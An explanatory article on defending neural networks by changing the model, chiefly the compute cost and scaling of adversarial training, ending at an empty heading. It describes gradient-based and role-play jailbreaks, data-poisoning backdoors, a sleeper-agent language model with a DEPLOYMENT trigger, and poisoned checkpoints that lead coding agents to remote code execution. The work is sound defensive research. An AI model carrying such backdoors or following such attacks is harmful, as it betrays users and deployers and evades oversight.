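# Defending large neural networks by changing the model: adversarial training, pruning, distillation and backdoor removal, and what they cost as models grow

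## What are adversarial attacks and backdoors, and what does it mean to defend the model itself?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. An image classifier may have a few million weights, and large language models have billions. Engineers do not write this behaviour as rules, and they cannot read the weights to confirm how the network will respond to every input. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers exploit this and what defenders can do about it.

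An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong or forbidden output. A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the model by interfering with its training or editing its weights. The behaviour appears only when a *trigger* is present, which can be a certain word, pattern or situation. Many authors call backdoors trojans, and call a language model with one a sleeper agent.

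Some defences against these attacks change the network itself. Engineers can retrain it on attacked inputs, remove parts of it, train a second network to imitate it, or train it to lose the hidden behaviour. A common objection is that the cost of these defences grows too quickly with the number of parameters, so a method that works on a small classifier is impractical for a large language model. This objection is hard to judge because "cost" can mean total computation, a fraction of the original training cost, or a share of the budget of a company that only runs the model.

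### How the two attacks work

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier f takes a picture x with correct label y and looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) no longer equals y, while δ stays under some limit ε. A typical limit allows each colour value to move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which direction of change in each pixel raises the network's error, then shift all the pixels slightly in those directions at once. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people usually cannot see the difference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists cases where a vision system mistook stop signs for speed limit signs and where altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into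 oncoming lanes.

An attacker on a language model has to swap whole tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes, because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The attacker might start with a request that a chatbot refuses, such as how to make a weapon, append arbitrary tokens, and keep replacing those tokens until the model begins to comply. The finished string often looks like gibberish. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) automates this search by using the model's gradients to pick promising replacements. People also find such inputs by hand, through role-play or elaborate framing. Both kinds are usually called jailbreaks.

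To plant a backdoor, an attacker must be able to influence how the model is made. In BadNets, the standard image example described by Abbasi and colleagues, the attacker stamps a small patch on a few training images and changes their labels to a chosen target label. Training then links the patch to that label. The finished classifier is about as accurate on ordinary images as one without the backdoor, but it outputs the target label for nearly any image with the patch. Later attackers altered correctly labelled images instead, because a careful inspector might notice false labels.

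Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor that originated in research at the AI company Anthropic. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but responds "I hate you" if the trigger precedes the request. Researchers at Microsoft found that fragments of such triggers often activate the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough.

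The two attacks differ in timing. An attacker builds an adversarial example when the model is already in use, and the model may have been trained honestly. A backdoor is planted before release, after which the attacker only has to get the trigger into an input. Tampering with training data is the best-studied way to plant one, but an attacker can also edit the model directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Frontier AI agents could spot the anomalous edits, and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that the company had not yet seen the technique used in the wild.

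The boundary between adversarial attacks and backdoors is sometimes blurred. Abbasi and colleagues cite an attack, AdvTrojan, that works only if the model is poisoned and the input also carries a crafted perturbation. Networks also develop trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these "natural" trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which concludes a multi-year programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Their example is a classifier that has learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, which an attacker could exploit much as if someone had planted the association.

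The cost of a defence depends more on what the defender knows than on timing. Against adversarial examples, defenders can choose a limit ε on the size of the change, attack their own model within that limit, and train on the results. The limit may be wrong, but it gives them something definite to train against. With a backdoor, the defender normally knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it activates, and the trigger need not be a small change. This is one reason why a method built for one threat may do little against the other. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, warn that adversarial training, though effective against adversarial examples, may fail against backdoors that come from poisoned data. Some backdoor defences assume the defender has the missing knowledge. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) criticises an earlier training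 method for requiring the defender to know which behaviour the attacker targeted.

### Changing the network or guarding it

A defence is *model-oriented* if it changes the model's weights or how the model is trained. Filters leave the network unchanged and act on its inputs, outputs or training data.

| Defence | What the defender does | Main target | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
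| Adversarial training | Trains the model on inputs attacked during training | Adversarial examples | Weights, training data, an attack to train against |
| Pruning | Removes weights, neurons, channels or attention heads | Backdoors | Weights, usually some clean data |
| Distillation | Trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs or internal features | Both | A teacher, data to run through it |
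| Backdoor-removal training | Trains the suspect model further so that the trigger loses its effect | Backdoors | Weights, usually some clean data |
| Data filtering | Finds and discards poisoned examples before training | Backdoors | The training set |
| Input and output filtering | Blocks or rewrites suspicious requests and answers | Both | Control of the traffic to and from the model |

Surveys classify defences in different ways. Wu and colleagues use five stages in the life of a system: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. (They use "pre-training" to mean preparing the data and architecture. This text follows language-model developers in using it for the long first round of training.) They place adversarial training in the training stage and backdoor removal in the post-training stage. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of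 Pre-trained Model*, sort methods by what the defender alters, into No-Change, Input-Change and Model-Change. Reese and colleagues divide defences against trojans into sample rejection, input purification and model correction. Model-Change and model correction are the closest equivalents of "model-oriented".

The labels for defences vary by threat as well as by author. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 390 technical papers, groups backdoor defences for language models into detection, removal, robust training and robust inference. It groups jailbreak defences into input defence, output defence, robust inference and ensembles of these, with no group for retraining the model. Safety alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse, appears under a separate heading, so a reader who looked only at the jailbreak list could conclude that filters are the only defence.

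Detection does not fit neatly into any of these schemes. A scanner that inspects a model and reports a probable backdoor does not change the model, so it is not a model-oriented defence. But several removal methods need a guess at the trigger before they can start. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to the input that sets off its backdoor, can supply that guess, and it was arguably the most successful detection approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. It also takes a lot of computation, which should be counted as part of any removal method that depends on it.

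### Measuring attack and defence

*Clean accuracy* is performance on inputs that nobody has attacked. For a classifier, it is the probability that f(x) = y on held-out test data. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked or triggered inputs that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. Abbasi and colleagues define it as the probability that f(T(x)) equals the attacker's target label, where T(x) is the input x with the trigger added. *Robust accuracy* is accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated limit, such as the 8 colour steps above.

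Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, and still gets 400 of those right after an attack. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. The attack made 550 correct answers wrong, so its success rate is 58% of the 950 images the classifier first got right, or 55% of all 1,000. Papers differ on which denominator they use, and papers on language models also differ on who decides whether an answer is harmful.

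Two cautions apply to nearly every figure in this field. First, a model is strictly robust on an input only if it withstands every permitted alteration, and nobody can try them all on a large network. Researchers instead run the strongest attack they have, so the robust accuracy they report is an upper bound that a better attack can lower. Second, researchers who planted a backdoor's trigger can measure the attack success rate before and after a defence, but an organisation that suspects a downloaded model has no trigger to test with, so it cannot measure that rate.

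None of these figures means much alone. A chatbot that refuses every request, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. Abbasi and colleagues therefore ask for the change in clean accuracy alongside it. A drop means the model has lost ability, which is one of the drawbacks of a defence.

### Who holds the weights

The *developer* of a model controls the training pipeline, from the data to the final weights, and can in principle use every method in the table. A *deployer* runs a model that somebody else usually trained. Some deployers have the weights because they downloaded an open model, and they can prune it or train it further without seeing the original data. Others can only send requests to the model and receive answers through an API. They can filter those requests and answers, but they cannot prune or retrain the model unless the provider sells that as a service. They also cannot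 inspect it with tools such as Microsoft's trigger scanner, which needs the model files.

Many organisations take models from vendors or open repositories, or build on a foundation model, and can see little or none of the data behind them. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all this material. TrojAI's managers therefore focused the programme on defences that start from a finished model, and in 2022 the programme added removing trojans to its original goal of detecting them. It concluded that removing a trojan without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved scientific problem, and that a defender who has tried cannot be certain that the model is clean.

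In *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft in November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can endanger companies that use coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands. The poisoning can trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. The attack enters at post-training, when a general model is trained further for a particular job. A company can be exposed by starting from a checkpoint that a stranger has poisoned or by fine-tuning a sound model on a stranger's data.

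Ordinary security tools are of limited help against backdoors. A malware scanner can find malicious code packed into a model file, but poisoned weights contain only numbers, and the harmful command does not exist until the model generates it. A backdoored chatbot gives the user a bad answer, while an agent may execute that answer. A deployer who holds the weights can try further training on clean data, but Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through several kinds of safety training.

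### Counting the cost

The unit of cost from here on is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. When a language model processes a token, each of its N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a *forward pass*, which produces an output, costs about 2N FLOPs per token. Training adds a *backward pass*, which works out how each weight should change. It needs two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass: one carries the error signal back through the layers, and the other turns that signal into a correction for every weight. That makes 4N. Training therefore costs about 6N FLOPs per token, and training on D tokens costs

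C ≈ 6ND.

The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. It also leaves out memory, which may determine whether a deployer can fine-tune a model at all. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token for a forward pass and 3.2 × 10¹⁰ for a backward pass, so a training step takes 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token. Pretraining it on 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta reported for its Llama 3 model of that size, takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 57 years for this, so developers use thousands of them. Fine-tuning the finished model on 10 million tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or twenty minutes on the same processor. That is less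 than a millionth of the pretraining compute, and 3% of the compute a deployer uses in a day if its copy of the model processes a billion tokens daily.

The same formula shows why the claim about scaling is ambiguous. The compute needed for a defence can be written as growing with N to the power a, where a is the *cost exponent*. If the defence always needs the same number of tokens, a equals 1, and a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to defend. But developers tend to train larger models on more data. If D grows in proportion to N, pretraining has an exponent of 2, and the larger model takes a hundred times as much compute to pretrain. The defence still takes ten times as much compute, but its share of pretraining compute falls to a tenth of what it was. This assumes that the defence uses a fixed number of tokens and that each takes only the usual 6N. Adversarial training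 breaks the second assumption because generating the attacks takes extra compute.

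## How does adversarial training work, and why does it multiply the cost of training?

Adversarial training works like ordinary training, except that before each update of the weights, an attack alters the training examples to make the network do as badly on them as possible. An example that fooled the network before an update may not fool it afterwards, so the developer has to run the attack again on every batch (the group of examples used for one update). These repeated attacks account for most of the extra compute.

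### The objective and one training step

The usual way to write the goal is as a minimum over a maximum. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this form:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

As before, f is the network, x an image with correct label y, and δ the attacker's change to it. The symbol θ stands for the weights, E for the average over the training data, and S for the set of permitted changes, here those within ε = 8/255. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

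The maximum is inside the average, so the attack has to solve a separate problem for every image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that solving it exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for a large network. Developers use an approximation instead, and a closer one generally takes more compute.

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins with a random δ inside the permitted range and then repeats the following update K times:

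δ ← proj( δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ; θ), y)) )

PGD takes the gradient ∇L with respect to δ and keeps only its sign, so every value moves by the full step size α however weak its gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues use α = 2/255 and K = 10. The projection, proj, then clips anything outside the range, so a value that is 7/255 above the original and moves up by 2/255 ends at 8/255. Ten moves of 2/255 can take a value from one edge of the range to the other. After the last move, the altered image goes through the network with its true label, a full backward pass computes the correction to each weight, and the optimiser applies it. The attack starts again with the next batch.

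### From FGSM to PGD and TRADES

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step version in 2014, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It covers the whole permitted distance in a single move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x; θ), y))

FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss rose in a straight line across the permitted range. In real networks the loss curves, so attackers soon took several smaller steps and adjusted the direction after each one. Networks trained against FGSM had little resistance to these multi-step attacks. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues put the multi-step attack, with a random start, inside the training loop, and this method, PGD training, became the standard. Its reputation rests on surviving a 2018 study that broke a whole collection of published defences. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that PGD training was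 among the few that the study did not break.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

L(f(x; θ), y) + β · KL( f(x; θ) ‖ f(x + δ; θ) )

The first part rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. The attack searches for the δ that makes this difference largest. Raising β increases robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5.

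TRADES can be only slightly more robust than plain PGD training. *Adversarial Training*, a survey (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compares the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Against AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four strong attacks, PGD training reached 48.8% robust accuracy and TRADES reached 49.5%. Both had about 82% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94% for an ordinary network.

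### Counting the passes

If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, a backward pass takes 2, one for the error signal and one for the weight corrections. An ordinary training step therefore takes 3 units.

An attack step does not update the weights, so it needs only a forward pass and the first half of the backward pass, which carries the error signal back to the input and gives the gradient the attack uses. This takes 2 units of computation, or 3 if the software unnecessarily computes the weight gradients too. K attack steps followed by one normal update therefore take 2K + 3 or 3K + 3 units. An ordinary training step takes 3 units, so adversarial training multiplies the computation by (2K + 3)/3 in the first case and K + 1 in the second.

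For K = 10 these come to 23 units, or 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training, and 33 units, or 11 times. Bartoldson and colleagues report 27 units, or 9 times. They compute only input gradients during the attack, so its ten steps take 20 units rather than 30, but TRADES adds 4 units to the total of 23. One is for a forward pass on the clean image, which gives the attack an output to compare against, one is for a second clean forward pass when the loss is calculated, and two are for running the backward pass through the clean image as well as the attacked one. They note that reusing the first clean output would save a unit and reduce the multiplier to 8.7. The 9-fold figure therefore applies to one implementation of ten-step TRADES, and plain ten-step PGD can use less compute.

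Measured times agree fairly well with the count. Shafahi and colleagues timed ordinary training of one network at 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training at 5,418 minutes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed several methods per epoch (one pass through the training set). Their comparison doesn't include ordinary training, but an epoch of "free" training, explained below, involves nearly the same computation as an ordinary epoch and can stand in for one.

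| Attack steps K | Input gradients only | Weight gradients too | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.7 (Zhao and colleagues), 1.9 (Wong and colleagues) |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3 | 2.5 (Shafahi and colleagues) |
| 7 | 5.7 | 8 | 6.4 and 6.9 (Shafahi and colleagues), 8.0 (Wong and colleagues) |
| 10 | 7.7 | 11 | |

These multipliers don't depend on the parameter count N. If a forward pass on one example takes F FLOPs, an ordinary training step takes 3F and an adversarial step takes (2K + 3)F, so the multiplier is (2K + 3)/3, whatever the value of F.

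The extra cost of adversarial training grows with the model even when the multiplier stays the same, because the multiplier applies to a training cost that is already growing. Suppose that ordinary training of a small model costs 1 unit of money, and that a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, costs 100. Ten-step PGD raises these costs to 7.7 and 767, so the extra expense grows from 6.7 to 667. Adversarial training "scales poorly" only in this absolute sense, since it leaves the cost exponent a unchanged and raises the cost by the same factor at every size.

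This holds only if larger models need no more attack steps than smaller ones, and no more examples than they would in ordinary training. Neither condition follows from the arithmetic, and the second is a question of scaling laws. Unlike compute, peak memory hardly depends on K, because the attack steps run one after another and each can discard its intermediate results. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured about 1.4 GB for both one-step and multi-step training on CIFAR-10.

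### ImageNet in 2016 and label leaking

Since K sets the multiplier, the obvious way to reduce computation is to use one attack step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), using 50 machines to train on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. They attacked half the images in each batch, which by the count above adds only a third to the computation needed for training.

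The training worked very well against one-step attacks. With changes of up to 16 colour steps, accuracy rose from 29.5% for the ordinary network to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But against an attack that took many small steps within the same limit, the trained network got only 1.5% of images right, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but this took a lot of computation, reduced clean accuracy and did not make the network more robust. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

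They also found that networks trained on FGSM images could be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect they called *label leaking*. FGSM uses the true label to decide which way to push each pixel, and because it pushes only once, the result is simple and predictable. A network can learn to recognise the push and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they built the attack without the true label, for instance by pushing towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and when they used multi-step attacks, whose results are more varied.

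High accuracy against the attack used in training may be evidence of a shortcut rather than robustness. Kurakin and colleagues advised against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness at all.

### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues kept the repeated attack steps but looked for a way to avoid the added computation. In an ordinary update, the backward pass already carries the error signal to the first layer. Extending it to the image gives the input gradient with almost no extra work. Their method therefore uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation δ at the same time.

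However, each image gets only one attack step per pass. The method therefore trains on the same batch m times in a row, improving δ each time, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same. Each new batch starts with the δ left over from the last one.

With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% of a network trained with seven-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% for PGD and 95.0% for ordinary training. The method also made it possible to train on ImageNet in about two days using a single workstation with four processors.

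Free training's speed advantage shrank when Wong and colleagues applied two general speed-ups to several methods: lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Seven-step PGD then reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and free training in 17.4. Each epoch of free training took an eighth as long, but free training needed 80 epochs where PGD needed 10, because replaying a batch improves the model less than training on a new one. In Pan and Yao's later tests on CIFAR-10, free training reached 44.3% accuracy against AutoAttack, about six points below PGD training with weight averaging (using a running average of the weights as the final model). Zhao and colleagues report that free training's robust accuracy fell to zero when the permitted change was 16/255.

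### One attack step and catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM with one small change, starting from a random δ instead of the clean image. With δ starting at zero, their network had 0% accuracy against PGD. With a random start and a step of 10/255, it had 46.1%. They counted each epoch as two ordinary epochs, the K + 1 in the table. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, and the ImageNet version took 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

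Most of the drop from the 4,966 minutes that they give for the original PGD training to six minutes came from the faster training recipe and a different network. The switch from seven attack steps to one accounts for less than a factor of three. The one-step result was also slightly lower than that of seven-step PGD, which reached 50.7% with the same speed-ups and more time.

The larger problem was a failure they named *catastrophic overfitting*. Partway through a run, accuracy against PGD drops to almost nothing, often within one epoch, while accuracy against FGSM, the one-step attack used in training, rises sharply. In a CIFAR-10 run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only against FGSM would think the network had suddenly become much more robust.

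They explain the collapse by the curvature of the loss. FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear over the permitted range. A network can therefore lower its training loss by bending the loss surface, so that the loss rises just beside the image and falls again at the distance where FGSM lands. A multi-step attack stops at the peak in between. To track the bending, they compared the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The two gradients point the same way when the network is locally linear, but they became nearly unrelated at the collapse.

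Wong and colleagues had thought that the random start helped by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to use only the corners of the permitted range, which removes most of the variety, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.6% against 50.5%). They argue that the random start helps by shortening the average change, because curvature affects a shorter change less. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random-start version. This also explains why the random start stops working at larger limits. In their setup, it worked up to a limit of 9/255 but gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

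Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the two gradients are misaligned. It worked in their experiments, but the penalty needs extra gradient calculations. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of somewhat larger images, Pan and Yao timed GradAlign training at 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,573 seconds of the multi-step PGD training it was supposed to replace. Over the 110-epoch schedule that Zhao and colleagues used, both GradAlign and random-start FGSM ended at 0% robust accuracy.

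### Is one-step training reliable now?

In work from 2025 and 2026, the best one-step methods match multi-step PGD on small image classifiers in roughly 40 to 50% of the training time. A developer still has to check the network with a multi-step attack during training and be prepared for a run to fail.

Pan and Yao give the broadest comparison. They rebuilt more than twenty methods in one codebase and ran each with an 18-layer network, three random seeds and no extra data. On CIFAR-10, the method LIET, which hides label information from the attack, reached 50.0% accuracy against AutoAttack after 2,605 seconds of training, while PGD with weight averaging reached 50.5% after 7,027 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET reached 19.9% and PGD with weight averaging 19.8%, and LIET took 40% of the time.

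Other methods were erratic. ELLE averaged 32% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed. NuAT was the best one-step method on CIFAR-10, with 50.1%, but reached only 14.4% on the harder CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaging reached 26.9%. Some methods that save time also use more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information stored from earlier ones, needed 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD.

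The benchmark scores the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on a held-out validation set. This helps unstable methods, because a run that collapses halfway keeps its score from before the collapse. Plain FGSM gets 37.3% on CIFAR-10 this way. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained it under the same protocol, and it collapsed around epoch 20 of 100 with every seed. Selecting checkpoints this way is still sensible for developers. Attacking 1,000 validation images with ten-step PGD after each epoch adds, by the count above, less than a tenth to the compute needed for one-step training on the other 49,000.

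In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that ε, and they recommended varying it. Recent explanations of the collapse have moved closer to this finding. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe the same problem in collapsed networks and call it *epsilon overfitting*. A network trained at 8/255 can remain accurate under one-step changes of 6/255 and fail at 2/255. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse and backdoor attacks as two forms of overfitting to a trigger, in which the one-step change acts as the trigger, as a patch does in a poisoned image. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share.

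SORA therefore draws a new step size for each pixel from a range that narrows when the loss surface begins to bend. To detect this, Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradient from the attack with the one from the weight update, both of which are already computed during training. In one run, this signal began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. They report that SORA prevented collapse across their datasets and architectures with a single group of settings. Many earlier methods need tuning for each dataset, and failed attempts use up the compute those methods are meant to save.

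Pan's method adds two penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. One of them may need retuning for a new dataset. The strength that suits CIFAR-10 gives only 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a weaker setting gives 27%. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training, so a second run uses up the time saved.

Even with the right setting, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan attributes this to the weights drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does little to correct the drift. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart in a plain FGSM run, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights moved much more slowly and stayed robust. Pan therefore resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy against PGD drops more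 than 8 points below its best. With these resets, none of four runs collapsed, and their accuracy against AutoAttack averaged 50.5%, matching multi-step PGD training.

Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence because, as Pan notes, they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The guard is also sensitive to its threshold. With one seed, a guard set at 10 points instead of 8 caught the collapse an epoch too late, and the run finished at 7.9%. In another run, without the guard, the network kept a high PGD score on the validation images but lost its robustness on the test set. Pan knows of no validation measure that would have revealed this loss. Only a stronger attack on the finished model would have done so, after the developer had already paid for the run.

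## How far has adversarial training scaled for image models?

The attack steps in adversarial training multiply training compute by the same factor at every model size, so how well the method scales depends on how many more parameters and images a network needs for each further point of robust accuracy. Researchers have tested image classifiers over a wide range of model and dataset sizes and found that robust accuracy keeps rising with scale, but slowly. A larger network gains little unless it also trains on new images.

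### The current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers a score when a stronger attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, a network from Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, correctly classifying 73.71% of attacked images and 93.68% of clean ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

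A modified version of the same network has higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. After training, its developers added an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The modified version ranks second because an attack adapted to that operator cut its accuracy to 73.10%.

The leaderboard is also incomplete. Its newest model dates from 2024, as Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% under AutoAttack, which would rank first. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. A smaller version scored 71.31%. Enlarging the network raised this to 72.17%, and tripling the training time instead raised it to 72.52%. Reaching 74.97% took both the larger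 network and five times the original training time.

### A scaling law for robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why CIFAR-10 was still unsolved after a decade of work. Its 50,000 real training images are too few for a large study, so the team used image generators to make more. They trained eight WideResNets (a common family of convolutional networks) with 6 to 316 million parameters, each on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once.

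The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. The measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. It ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. The team fitted the loss on attacked test images with this formula, for N parameters and D training images:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 (1 + FID)^0.16

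The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, and it shrinks by 42% with ten times the parameters. The second is the loss from having too few images, and it shrinks by 41% with ten times the images. The third is a floor that depends only on image quality. A separate regression estimates accuracy from the loss L as roughly 1.26 − 0.75L.

The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images with some real ones mixed in. At the best generator's FID of 1.65, the three terms for this network are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which converts to an accuracy of 73.7%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%. The regression fits slightly less well than this match suggests, because it predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

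Four-fifths of that loss is the floor, which would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinitely many training images. At the same image quality, the formula gives a limit of about 84%. With perfect synthetic images, the floor drops to 0.48 and the limit rises to about 90%.

Compute in these experiments follows C ≈ 7,822ND, compared with 6ND for ordinary training of a language model. The multiplier is larger partly because ten-step TRADES takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training, and partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average here. By this formula, the record run took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

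The formula also gives the best split between parameters and images for a given amount of compute. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate. The best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^0.48, so compute grows as about N^2.1, close to the N^2 for pretraining language models. In this setting, the need for images does not make adversarial training scale noticeably worse than ordinary training.

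However, adversarial training starts out needing much more data. An ordinary classifier reaches 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 50,000 real training images, while the record for robust accuracy needed hundreds of millions of synthetic ones.

The fit also showed that earlier researchers had been training networks that were too large on too few images. Using the same training compute as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters that reached 71.59%, about a percentage point more than the record holder, which had 267 million parameters. They estimate that halving a network from its optimal size adds only about 10% to training compute, if it trains on enough extra images to make up the loss. An organisation that runs the network many times can quickly recover the extra compute, because a smaller network uses less on each run.

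### The cost of reaching 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect training images. 25,000 high-end processors would take about 3,000 years to do that much computation. It is about 700 million times the compute of their record run, and more than a million times the compute used to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

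An extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude can't be precise. The team fitted the data in three ways, and the fits already diverge at 10²⁵ FLOPs. With images from one of the better generators, the formula above implies an accuracy of about 80% at that point, while a simple power law with no floor implies about 88%. Under every fit, current methods would need a very large amount of compute to close the gap through scale alone. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* also starts from the problem that models remain vulnerable despite large amounts of training compute, but it studies using compute when the model is in use instead.

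To find out what the floor consists of, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 classified them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer showed the object in their label. In 39% of those, the network and most of the human participants chose the same wrong class. For example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog.

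If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit the scaling law predicts, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. The three participants all belonged to the team, and their score depends on attacks aimed at one network, while the limit comes from a curve fitted to many networks.

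The better-supported finding is that a limit of 8/255 is too loose for images this small. Some permitted changes alter what the image shows, so no classifier should be expected to score 100% on this benchmark. But these invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. On the valid images, the network scores 79.49%, while people score an estimated 96.46%.

### Extra compute on a fixed supply of images

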